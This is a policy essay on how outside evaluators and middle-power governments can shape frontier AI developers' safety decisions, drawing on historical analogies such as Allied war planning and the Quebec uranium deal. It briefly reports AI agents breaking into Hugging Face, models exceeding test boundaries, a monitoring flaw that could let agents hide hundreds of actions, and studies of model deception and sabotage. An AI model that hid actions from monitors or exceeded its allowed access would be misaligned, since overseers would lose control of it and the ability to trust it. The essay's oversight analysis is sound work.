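These accounts come from the companies, which naturally prefer to publicize problems they fixed. The changes were also fairly easy to make, and neither company said they had delayed a release. The institutes could report a fault, and the American one could tell its own government, but only the developer could stop the release. The American institute also found its faults in a product that people were already using.

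### A safety board that Microsoft bypassed

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board that had the power, at least on paper, to stop a release. It included people from both companies, and either company was supposed to get the board's approval before releasing OpenAI's most capable models. Neither company was clearly the dominant party, because OpenAI trained the models but relied on Microsoft for money and computing power.

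In late 2022, Microsoft tested its search engine, Bing, with an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times about the test in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it during the meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

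Both companies had ample access to the model, so a lack of access did not cause the failure. The safety board had no findings to act on because Microsoft had not asked it for a review. According to Kokotajlo, the board also did nothing to stop a wider release once it knew about the test. Microsoft ran Bing and could add the model to it without anyone else's help. Air traffic controllers could stop an airline from flying a banned aircraft to Paris, but no one had a similar role in Microsoft's release of the model to its users.

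### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

Most of the reviewers discussed so far saw only what a developer prepared for them, and they often had little time. Embedded evaluators would stay longer and see roughly what employees see. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them for all leading developers on 12 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They were the first step in his plan for pacing AI development.

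According to the law firm Holland & Knight, they would check that a company follows its own safety procedures, report incidents as they happen and independently assess how its models behave. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. But the government appoints bank supervisors, and a bank has to accept them even if it dislikes them.

Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But in negotiations as late as 5 October, both companies had wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade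 secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted the right only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

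Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports METR's terms at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes at length the announcements that give the terms for Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers.

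| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
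| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Two reports, but OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR may question them publicly | Only of confidential information, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

The METR arrangement is the closest to what Amodei proposed. Anthropic offers less to its other evaluators. In the lowest of its three tiers, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

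OpenAI's other agreements are also narrow. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI does not release. Goodfire studies the inner workings of AI models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

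None of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although such checks were one of the main purposes of Amodei's proposal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord requires an outside auditor but not an embedded one.

Apollo's limited access to employees is another weak point. Apollo may speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships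 over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher and points out that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired also objected that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but they worked closely with outside investigators on its July incident and know what investigators need to see.

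These terms are still better than the public could reasonably have expected a year earlier, but they fall well short of what Altman promised in September.

### Who chooses the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The published terms give no vote to customers, smaller developers or foreign governments. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, likewise lets developers decide when and how deeply it is useful to involve outside assessors.

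Smaller parties do have a few indirect ways to take part in such reviews. In October, Anthropic was in talks with Hugging Face about having it serve as an evaluator. Hugging Face had been harmed by another developer's safety choice, and this role would give it a look inside a leading developer. But it would be there at Anthropic's invitation, not as a representative of similar companies.

Apollo and Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, both began in London, but this doesn't give Britain a say because neither reports to the British government. Faculty now belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic pays for Faculty's work. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should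 have no other significant business with the companies they assess. More than 200 researchers had signed a letter calling for independent reviews by October, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* (2026).

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, may ask for an external review of the company's risk reports and could choose the reviewer. It had not asked for one for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A foreign government could at least write to the trustees and suggest a reviewer.

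Developers have real reasons to be selective about who tests their models. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests run by two outside partners. METR had two security incidents earlier that year, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes no sensitive information was lost. A developer can reasonably ask an evaluator to show that it can keep secrets and contain a dangerous model. But a government-approved list of qualified evaluators could address those concerns without leaving the choice to the developer.

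### Whether dependence on access softens the findings

A reviewer who depends on a developer for access has a reason to be lenient, because the developer can invite someone else next time. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. It is funded by donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates. But the companies do give it free access to their models. If any one company withdrew that access, METR could probably keep operating, but its reports on that company would be much less informative.

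METR's report of 5 November 2026 is the best evidence against this objection, because it includes a criticism of Anthropic that a reviewer trying to please its host would have left out. METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was responsible for much of the acceleration. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's chief executive was then calling for the industry to slow down, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also wrote that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

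METR has also changed what Anthropic publishes. In February 2026, Anthropic issued a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed it, received a revised version on 3 March and expected the public version to follow. In May, METR (2026) described a similar process for a report on AI that automates research. Anthropic revised its text in both cases, but we can't tell from this whether its conduct changed as well.

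A review of OpenAI's monitoring system offers better evidence of changed conduct. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher each from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system, which watches OpenAI's internal agents. They found several, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

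OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. They also gave OpenAI the right to remove sensitive information, and could not reveal on their own what it had removed. In the earlier report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI removed non-public information and also changed the structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said their main conclusions remained, but tone and emphasis affect which findings a journalist or minister notices.

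METR said that Anthropic had also cut most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its November conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and that the public therefore had to trust METR's judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, but it also suits Anthropic's interest in protecting its trade secrets.

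Reviewers can soften a report in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Any company taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw partway through for any reason. METR let the companies remove non-public information about themselves, and mentioned this only where it judged the removals highly relevant to its conclusions. It sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. These terms may have been necessary to get several rivals to take part, but outsiders cannot know whether METR avoided a question because a company might have left.

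Legal authority does not fully solve this problem either. The FAA had the power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX, but it still missed the fault because it relied on Boeing for information and staff. EASA was in a better position because Boeing could not choose a more agreeable regulator for Europe, and EASA used that position to conduct its own review.

Dependence on access does not seem to have softened METR's main conclusions so far, but it has limited the questions evaluators may ask and the evidence others may see. Smaller parties need that evidence. For example, a foreign ministry that reads the November report learns that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but not exactly why, so it would struggle to say what Anthropic should do differently.

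## Alternative plans

A government that knows what a developer should do differently can present it as a plan. An *alternative plan* is a detailed course of action that smaller parties propose to replace or amend the dominant party's own. It sets out who would do what, unlike a complaint.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model after 30 days of its own tests. A group of states could ask it to amend the plan by adding an outside tester. They could also propose a full substitute, such as an international body that decides when any company may release such a model. Or they could start a rival project outside the coalition and train a model under stricter rules.

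The dominant developer can accept an amendment fairly easily because it can keep the rest of its plan. A substitute plan takes control away from the developer, so it usually needs the consent of the developer or its host state. States can start a rival project without anyone's consent, but the project won't affect the developer's safety choices unless it takes away customers or gives the states a better alternative to a deal with the developer.

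### How Britain replaced an American plan in 1942

By early 1942, the United States and Britain had agreed to defeat Germany before Japan but not on how to do it. In April, General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, took a plan to London. It called for 48 divisions, 30 of them American, to invade France in the spring of 1943. It also included a smaller emergency landing in autumn 1942, to be launched if the Soviet Union was about to collapse or Germany suddenly weakened. The British chiefs of staff accepted the plan in principle but had serious doubts about the 1942 landing.

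The United States was not yet the dominant party, because it could not land in France without Britain. It expected to have only about three and a half divisions ready in Britain by September, so most of the men in an emergency landing would have been British. On 8 July, British Prime Minister Winston Churchill told President Roosevelt that no responsible British commander would recommend such a landing, and urged one in French North Africa instead.

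Marshall and Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, responded by recommending that the United States turn to the war against Japan if Britain would not commit to landing in France. Marshall later called this a bluff, though the historian Mark Stoler has argued that it was more serious. Roosevelt rejected the idea. He wanted American troops to fight Germans somewhere in 1942 and sent both men to London to settle where. The British again refused to land in France, which left North Africa as the main option. The Allies landed in Morocco and Algeria on 8 November.

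The North African plan had not been enough by itself. Churchill and Roosevelt had discussed the same operation in Washington the previous winter, but the Allies had shelved it in March. By July, Britain had refused to supply the troops for the American plan, and Roosevelt had set a deadline. Still, it helped that Churchill had another operation to offer. If he had simply refused to land in France, Roosevelt might have listened more carefully to King.

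### Casablanca and the end of British control

The Allies met at Casablanca in January 1943 to decide what to do after North Africa. The British brought a headquarters ship full of planners, files and communications equipment, and their chiefs had settled most of their differences beforehand. Marshall and King brought only a few planners, one of whom, Albert Wedemeyer, wrote afterwards that "we came, we listened and we were conquered". When an American raised an objection, the British could quickly produce a paper on shipping or German troop movements to answer it.

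The conference chose to invade Sicily that summer, which made a full invasion of France in 1943 very unlikely. The Americans did get some of what they wanted, including continued operations against Japan and a further build-up of forces in Britain.

Preparation probably mattered more at Casablanca than it had in July, but the British had other advantages. Large Allied armies were already in North Africa, and taking them back to Britain would have used scarce ships. The American chiefs also disagreed among themselves. Marshall cared most about France, King about the Pacific, and General Henry Arnold, who led the air forces, about bombing Germany.

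The Americans then enlarged their planning staffs and came to the next conference, in Washington in May, with prepared papers and a more united position. The Allies set 1 May 1944 as the target date for invading France and agreed to move seven divisions from the Mediterranean to Britain. At Tehran that November, Stalin also backed the invasion, and Churchill's hopes for new operations in the eastern Mediterranean faded. In the summer of 1944, the British tried to cancel a landing in southern France so that its troops could stay in Italy. Roosevelt refused, and the landing went ahead on 15 August.

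Comparing these decisions helps to separate the effect of the plans from that of the troops and of American divisions:

| Decision | British plan | Troops | American leaders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 1941–42 | North Africa, in outline | Few to spare on either side | Roosevelt interested, Army doubtful | Allies shelved it |
| July 1942 | North Africa | Mostly British for a landing in France | Roosevelt against Marshall and King | North Africa |
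| January 1943 | Sicily, in detail | Both countries' troops already nearby | Army, Navy and air forces divided | Sicily |
| Summer 1944 | Stay in Italy, in detail | Increasingly American | United | American plan |

British staff work was still very good in 1944, but it no longer decided the result. Britain had few men left to mobilise, and most of the divisions still to come were American. The number of troops at the front does not fully explain the change, because slightly more British and Canadian than American troops landed in Normandy on 6 June.

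The better-prepared plan seems to have mattered most when the Americans could not agree on a plan of their own or could not carry it out. Once they could do both, it mattered little. This is discouraging for middle powers, because a leading AI developer can usually carry out its plan without them.

### The call by 20 states and the EU

The main plan from middle powers so far is a one-page declaration that Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text, which has three requests:

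- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that all regions have access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

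The declaration's first signatories were the president of the European Commission and the leaders of 20 states, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. (Some reports say 22 states, probably because there are 22 signatures, but two are from Finland and one is the Commission's.) *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 21 countries had signed by the next day. The declaration remains open, but few others seem to have signed. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) still referred to 20 countries and the EU.

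The first two requests would amend the leaders' plans. Companies would keep building models but would have to test them and let outsiders check the results. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that the declaration does not directly call for a slowdown. The third request could eventually lead to a substitute for those plans, if the new institution gained the power to decide what happens when a model crosses a threshold. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the declaration sets no thresholds, creates no agency and binds nobody.

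Stubb would prefer an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but he told Politico that the options should stay open so that nobody rejects it merely because it is under the UN. He also said that guardrails would be in the interest of both the United States and China, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report of the interview. That may well be true, but the declaration offers neither country anything specific in return for agreeing and sets no consequences for a leader that refuses. The signatories could make access to their markets conditional on testing, but the declaration does not commit them to this.

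Neither the United States nor China signed. At the UN that week, Trump said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls super intelligence and again dismissed concerns about AI as a "hoax", according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

By the counterfactual test, there is little evidence so far that the declaration changed a safety choice. Eight days after it, six companies promised outside auditing in the White House Accord. But Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators nine days before the declaration, and its signatories welcomed "recently launched initiatives", so the companies were already moving towards outside evaluation. The declaration mainly added a call for mandatory testing, and the Accord is voluntary.

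Some critics think the signatories chose the wrong plan. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the American government to enforce their existing laws instead, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported. Enforcement would be much faster if it worked. But most of the 20 states are outside the EU and have no comparable AI law to enforce, so a joint declaration was one of the few things they could do together.

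### What two leading developers signed in Paris

France did not sign the September declaration, but President Emmanuel Macron organised his own text, the Paris Call, at a remote meeting of governments and companies on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Paris Call cites the September declaration, which all six except France had signed.

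Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as smaller developers such as Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face. Google, Meta and xAI are not listed as signatories.

The signatories promised to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. If the companies do this, smaller states will be able to compare the results without negotiating access to each developer. Companies could also gain, because the text supports clear and predictable regulation, and one shared set of tests would cost them less than a different set in every country.

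The developers kept a good deal of freedom, however. They promised to comply with safety standards established or recognised by unnamed "competent national authorities". If an American company takes this to mean the US government, the promise adds little, since Washington has disclaimed mandatory licensing. The announcement also gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Breaking this public promise might embarrass a company but would not stop a release.

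The two governments' copies of the text also differ slightly. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's version, includes "verification" in a list of areas that urgently need results, and the Canadian version leaves it out. This may only be an editing mistake, but outsiders would need verification to find out whether the companies had kept their promises.

The Paris Call is the clearest indication that leading developers will sign a text organised by middle powers. An earlier declaration was signed by 20 states and no companies. Seven weeks later, two leading developers signed the Paris Call, but only six states did, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

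### Britain's proposed G20 compact

Britain did not sign the September declaration either. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles, and he may have thought that joining one group would make this harder. Late in 2026, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027.

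10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should benefit the public, for example in medicine, and people who would misuse it should not have access to it.

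Developers would have to carry out most of this, and governments would have to make sure they did. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered to evaluate models and help other countries do the same. It was due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026. Leaders would then sign the compact at their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

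Unusually good staff work supports this amendment. The British institute's annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million its American counterpart receives, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain might therefore arrive in Manchester better prepared than the Americans, as it did at the 1943 Casablanca Conference. American officials would gain technical work that their own institute may struggle to pay for, and developers might gain a set of standards that many countries accept.

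But Britain also had troops in the field at Casablanca, and it has nothing similar in AI. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the journalist Tom Ough thinks Britain could gain leverage by developing open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres. That would give it something to contribute besides advice, but it would take years and a lot of money.

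The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the compact or weaken it until it required very little. The group has also just adopted a different text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which emphasises productivity, competitiveness and growth. It did so on 2 September 2026, under American chairmanship. All the members backed Washington's preference for existing regulators over new ones, as TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported, though they still disagreed about oversight and safety. Britain would have to persuade the same governments to go considerably further a year later.

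In September, before Britain published its four guardrails, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which suggests how he might reply to them. Burnham also discussed the risks with Amodei and with Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. Anthropic and Google DeepMind could adopt the guardrails before 2027 without waiting for the G20, and Britain would lose little by asking them to.

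### Plans that would change who builds AI

The September declaration and the British compact would leave the same companies building the same kinds of models. Researchers have proposed more drastic plans. Several are aimed specifically at *superintelligence*, which here means AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

| Proposal | Who would carry it out | What the leaders would gain | What happens if a leader refuses |
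|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement led by the United States and China | Both governments, then other states that join | Assurance that the other has stopped | The agreement cannot work |
| US-led partnership with allies | The American government, companies and allied states | Money, supplies and political support | Allies have no project to join |
| Middle-power coalition against superintelligence | Middle powers | Protection from a race neither may be able to control | Members put economic pressure on it |
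| Middle-power frontier developer | Middle powers and their companies | Possibly a partner in safety research | Members can go ahead, with difficulty |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. The agreement would ban training models with more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold for a frontier model under California's law. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The United States and China would have the first seats on the agreement's council.

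Giving the leaders those seats is a sensible way to make the plan attractive to them, since neither is likely to stop its own developers under rules that other states control. It would also make their dominance official. A middle power that proposed this plan could get a much safer outcome but still have very little say in the council's decisions. If either leader refused, the other would have little reason to accept the limits.

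Under the proposed US-led partnership, the American government would build the most advanced AI jointly with private companies and allied states, with Intelsat as a model. Allies would accept some limits on supporting competing projects in exchange for a share of the benefits and some votes. The United States would gain a more secure supply of chips and equipment, much of which already comes from those allies. But if the American government can get these through Pax Silica, it might see no reason to share votes. Allies would also need to settle their rights before contributing any money.

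The third proposal in the table assumes that the leaders may refuse. Middle powers would stop dangerous AI research in their own countries, restrict trade with states that continued it, and try to recruit enough members that even the United States and China would prefer to join. Most of the likely members have no frontier developer, so they would lose little at first by stopping research, but they would lose much more by restricting trade. The plan depends almost entirely on whether they would accept those losses for long enough.

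The last proposal is a true rival project. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from T7, a network of think tanks that advises the G7, argues that mid-sized economies now have to choose between depending on others and trying to do everything alone. It recommends that the G7 start with a shared computing cluster for public-interest research. Once the participating states had gained experience and learned to trust one another, they could jointly fund and govern frontier research.

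Starting with a cluster is sensible because it would have uses, such as letting safety researchers test open-weight models, even if the states never built a leading model. But the G7 includes the United States, which might join the project and dominate it, or stay out and leave the others short of hardware. The middle powers have far less computing capacity than the United States, and most would have to buy American-designed chips to add more.

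A middle-power developer might not make the leaders more careful either. It could show that a company can test its models for longer and still sell them, and it would give customers an alternative if they objected to an American developer's safety choices. But if it came close to the frontier, the leaders might treat it as one more competitor and test less to stay ahead. The states that funded it would also be tempted to reduce testing, especially after spending billions on a model that was not selling. They could reduce this risk by writing the testing rules into the developer's founding agreement, before it had a product to release.

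## Pressure: withholding, market rules and publicity

*Pressure* means giving the dominant party more to lose by keeping its present course. A developer that has turned down an outside plan may then reconsider it. A state can refuse to supply chips, or close its market to models that have not passed certain tests. A company that a developer has harmed can tell the public what happened.

These methods don't require an invitation from the leader, so they appeal to parties the leader doesn't consult. But they usually also hurt the party that uses them, and the leader may retaliate.

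### When a threat to withhold something works

A leader is most likely to give way if it needs the thing withheld, cannot soon replace it, and believes that the smaller party can bear the cost of withholding it. A rough calculation combines the three:

expected loss = loss per month × months needed to find a replacement × chance that the smaller party carries out its threat

Suppose a state threatens to close data centres that a developer uses unless the developer meets a safety demand. Closure would cost the developer $100 million a month for the 20 months it would take to replace them, and the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the state would carry out the threat. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the developer should accept the demand if meeting it would cost less than that.

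If the developer could rent other data centres within two months, the expected loss would fall to $100 million. It would also fall to $100 million if the developer put the chance at 5%, perhaps because thousands of local jobs depend on the data centres.

The calculation leaves out the precedent that a concession sets. A leader may refuse a small ally, even at a large loss, to discourage bigger allies from making the same demand.

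A smaller party can more easily bear the consequences of withholding something if it has a good alternative to the coalition, but it can apply pressure without leaving. The European aviation regulator did this when it kept the Boeing 737 MAX out of its airspace.

### British consent and Congolese uranium

During the Second World War, Britain gained a say in whether the United States would use an atomic bomb. British scientists had been ahead in 1941, but by early 1943 the American project was far larger and its managers had stopped sharing most of their information with Britain. In Brown's account, the standoff lasted until Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943.

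The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) committed Britain and the United States never to use atomic weapons against each other, and not to use them against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain also conceded that the American president would set the terms on which it shared in any postwar industrial or commercial benefits, as the State Department official Arneson recalled in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

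On 4 July 1945, a British representative in Washington gave his government's consent to using the atomic bomb against Japan. Churchill had approved it without much discussion, so Britain never tested whether a refusal would have stopped the Americans.

Britain's access to uranium was probably worth more than its right of consent. The richest known ore came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Some of it was about 65% uranium oxide, while most other mines had ore with less than 1%. The mine supplied roughly two-thirds of the uranium for the American wartime project. It belonged to Union Minière, a Belgian company in which British investors held a large minority stake, so the Americans wanted British help in dealing with it. (The Congolese who dug up the ore had no part in these negotiations.)

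In September 1944, Belgium gave the United States and Britain first claim on this uranium for ten years, in return for a share in any commercial use of nuclear energy from it. Belgium had little bargaining power because the Allies had liberated Brussels only that month. It had more by the late 1940s because American bomb production depended on the mine. Belgium later obtained a higher price, which helped to pay for its own nuclear research, and American help with a civil nuclear programme. It had bargained for money and knowledge, and gained no say in how many bombs the United States built or when it might use them.

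Britain and the United States shared the ore about equally from 1946. Britain stockpiled most of its half, which it did not yet need, while American officials feared a shortage. The United States therefore needed Britain's ore and could not quickly get more elsewhere.

But Britain was short of dollars and hoping for American aid under the Marshall Plan, so it could hardly risk a quarrel. In May 1947, members of the congressional committee on atomic energy first learned of the Quebec Agreement, and some were appalled that a foreign government had a veto. One of them, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, threatened to oppose further aid to Britain unless it gave up the veto and let the United States have more of the uranium.

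The two governments settled both matters on 7 January 1948. Britain gave up its right of consent and let the United States have all the Congo's production for the next two years, with more from the British stockpile if necessary. In return, Britain was freed from the American president's control over commercial benefits, and the two sides agreed to exchange information in nine technical areas. A US State Department briefing described the arrangement as informal and interim, so that it would not need the Senate's approval, and praised it for "putting everything in one package". American officials then interpreted the nine areas narrowly, and Britain learned less than it had hoped.

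Britain had used its uranium mainly to get information. It might have kept the veto by refusing to release any ore, but it would have risked its economic recovery for a right it had no practical way to enforce, since an American president in a crisis could have ordered a nuclear attack without Britain's consent.

British governments soon wanted their say back. *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation* (Jones, 2011) describes how they pressed between 1950 and 1954 for a formal promise that the United States would consult them before using the bomb anywhere, while the Americans insisted on deciding alone. In January 1952, Truman and Churchill announced that using the American bomber bases in England in an emergency would be a joint decision, in the light of the circumstances at the time. That qualification gave the United States some room to act first. Still, the Americans needed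 those bases to reach the Soviet Union, and Britain got a public commitment about them that it could not get about the bomb in general.

### New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships

New Zealand had much less to withhold. It was allied with the United States and Australia under the ANZUS treaty of 1951. In July 1984 its voters elected a Labour government, led by David Lange, that had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. The US Navy refused to confirm or deny that a given ship carried nuclear weapons, and it could not reassure Lange about one ship without weakening that policy everywhere.

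Early in 1985, the United States proposed a visit by the USS *Buchanan*, an old destroyer that ran on conventional fuel but could carry nuclear weapons. Lange's government refused the visit because it could not be sure the ship was carrying none. The United States called off joint exercises and cut back the intelligence it shared. In August 1986 it suspended its promise to defend New Zealand, and the following year New Zealand's parliament made the ban law.

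New Zealand did not change American policy. In September 1991, President George H.W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off American surface ships, but he was responding to the collapse of Soviet power. The next American warship to visit New Zealand, the USS *Sampson*, came in November 2016, after the country's prime minister said he was satisfied that it complied with the law.

The US Navy could easily do without New Zealand's ports because it had Australian ones nearby. It was much more worried about Japan, which had its own rule against nuclear weapons and hosted bases the navy needed. If Lange had won an exception, Japanese voters might have demanded one too. Washington therefore had a reason to treat a small ally more harshly than the loss of a few port visits would justify.

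New Zealand did achieve its main aim of keeping the weapons out. It could also withstand the consequences, because no country was likely to invade it and the United States did not impose trade sanctions.

A small country that bans an AI model could similarly protect some of its own people without changing how the developer tests it. The protection would be less complete, because an AI agent can break into a country's computers from servers on another continent.

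### Chip-making machines

Within about a decade, the United States found other sources of uranium in Canada, South Africa and the American West. The machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing the most advanced chips would probably be harder to replace. The Netherlands could therefore, in theory, stop sales of the machines until American developers agreed to test their models for longer.

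Such a ban would reach the developers only through a long chain of other companies. ASML sells its machines to chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to the owners of data centres. Those data centres would keep running after a ban, and TSMC could keep using the machines it already had while spare parts lasted. Developers might not notice a shortage for a year or more, too late to affect a release planned for next month. Taiwan would suffer first, although it doesn't make the developers' safety choices.

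The United States could also retaliate quickly, because ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, including a light source made in San Diego. So far, the United States has used the Dutch position more than the Dutch have. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government held back a licence that ASML needed to ship these machines to China.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal". That seems right for a total ban, but smaller steps would do less economic damage. For example, a government could attach a safety condition to its approval of a new factory or data centre without interrupting existing supply.

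US-led groupings make even this harder. Pax Silica and the supply-chain declaration of November 2026 both commit members to protecting the flow of AI technology among themselves. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the declaration concerns technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. Members could use these groupings' meetings to ask for better testing by American developers, but a member that threatened to cut off supplies would be doing what the groupings exist to prevent.

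Forethought, a research organisation, has discussed a friendlier bargain, in which allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them access to frontier AI. It worries that the United States might break the deal once it no longer needed its allies. For a much later stage, it suggests giving allies the means to destroy American data centres if they lose access. No American government seems likely to agree to this, and an ally that demanded it could easily start the confrontation it feared. Exchanging chips for access is more realistic, but it wouldn't make the models any safer unless the allies asked for that too.

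### What the EU asks of developers

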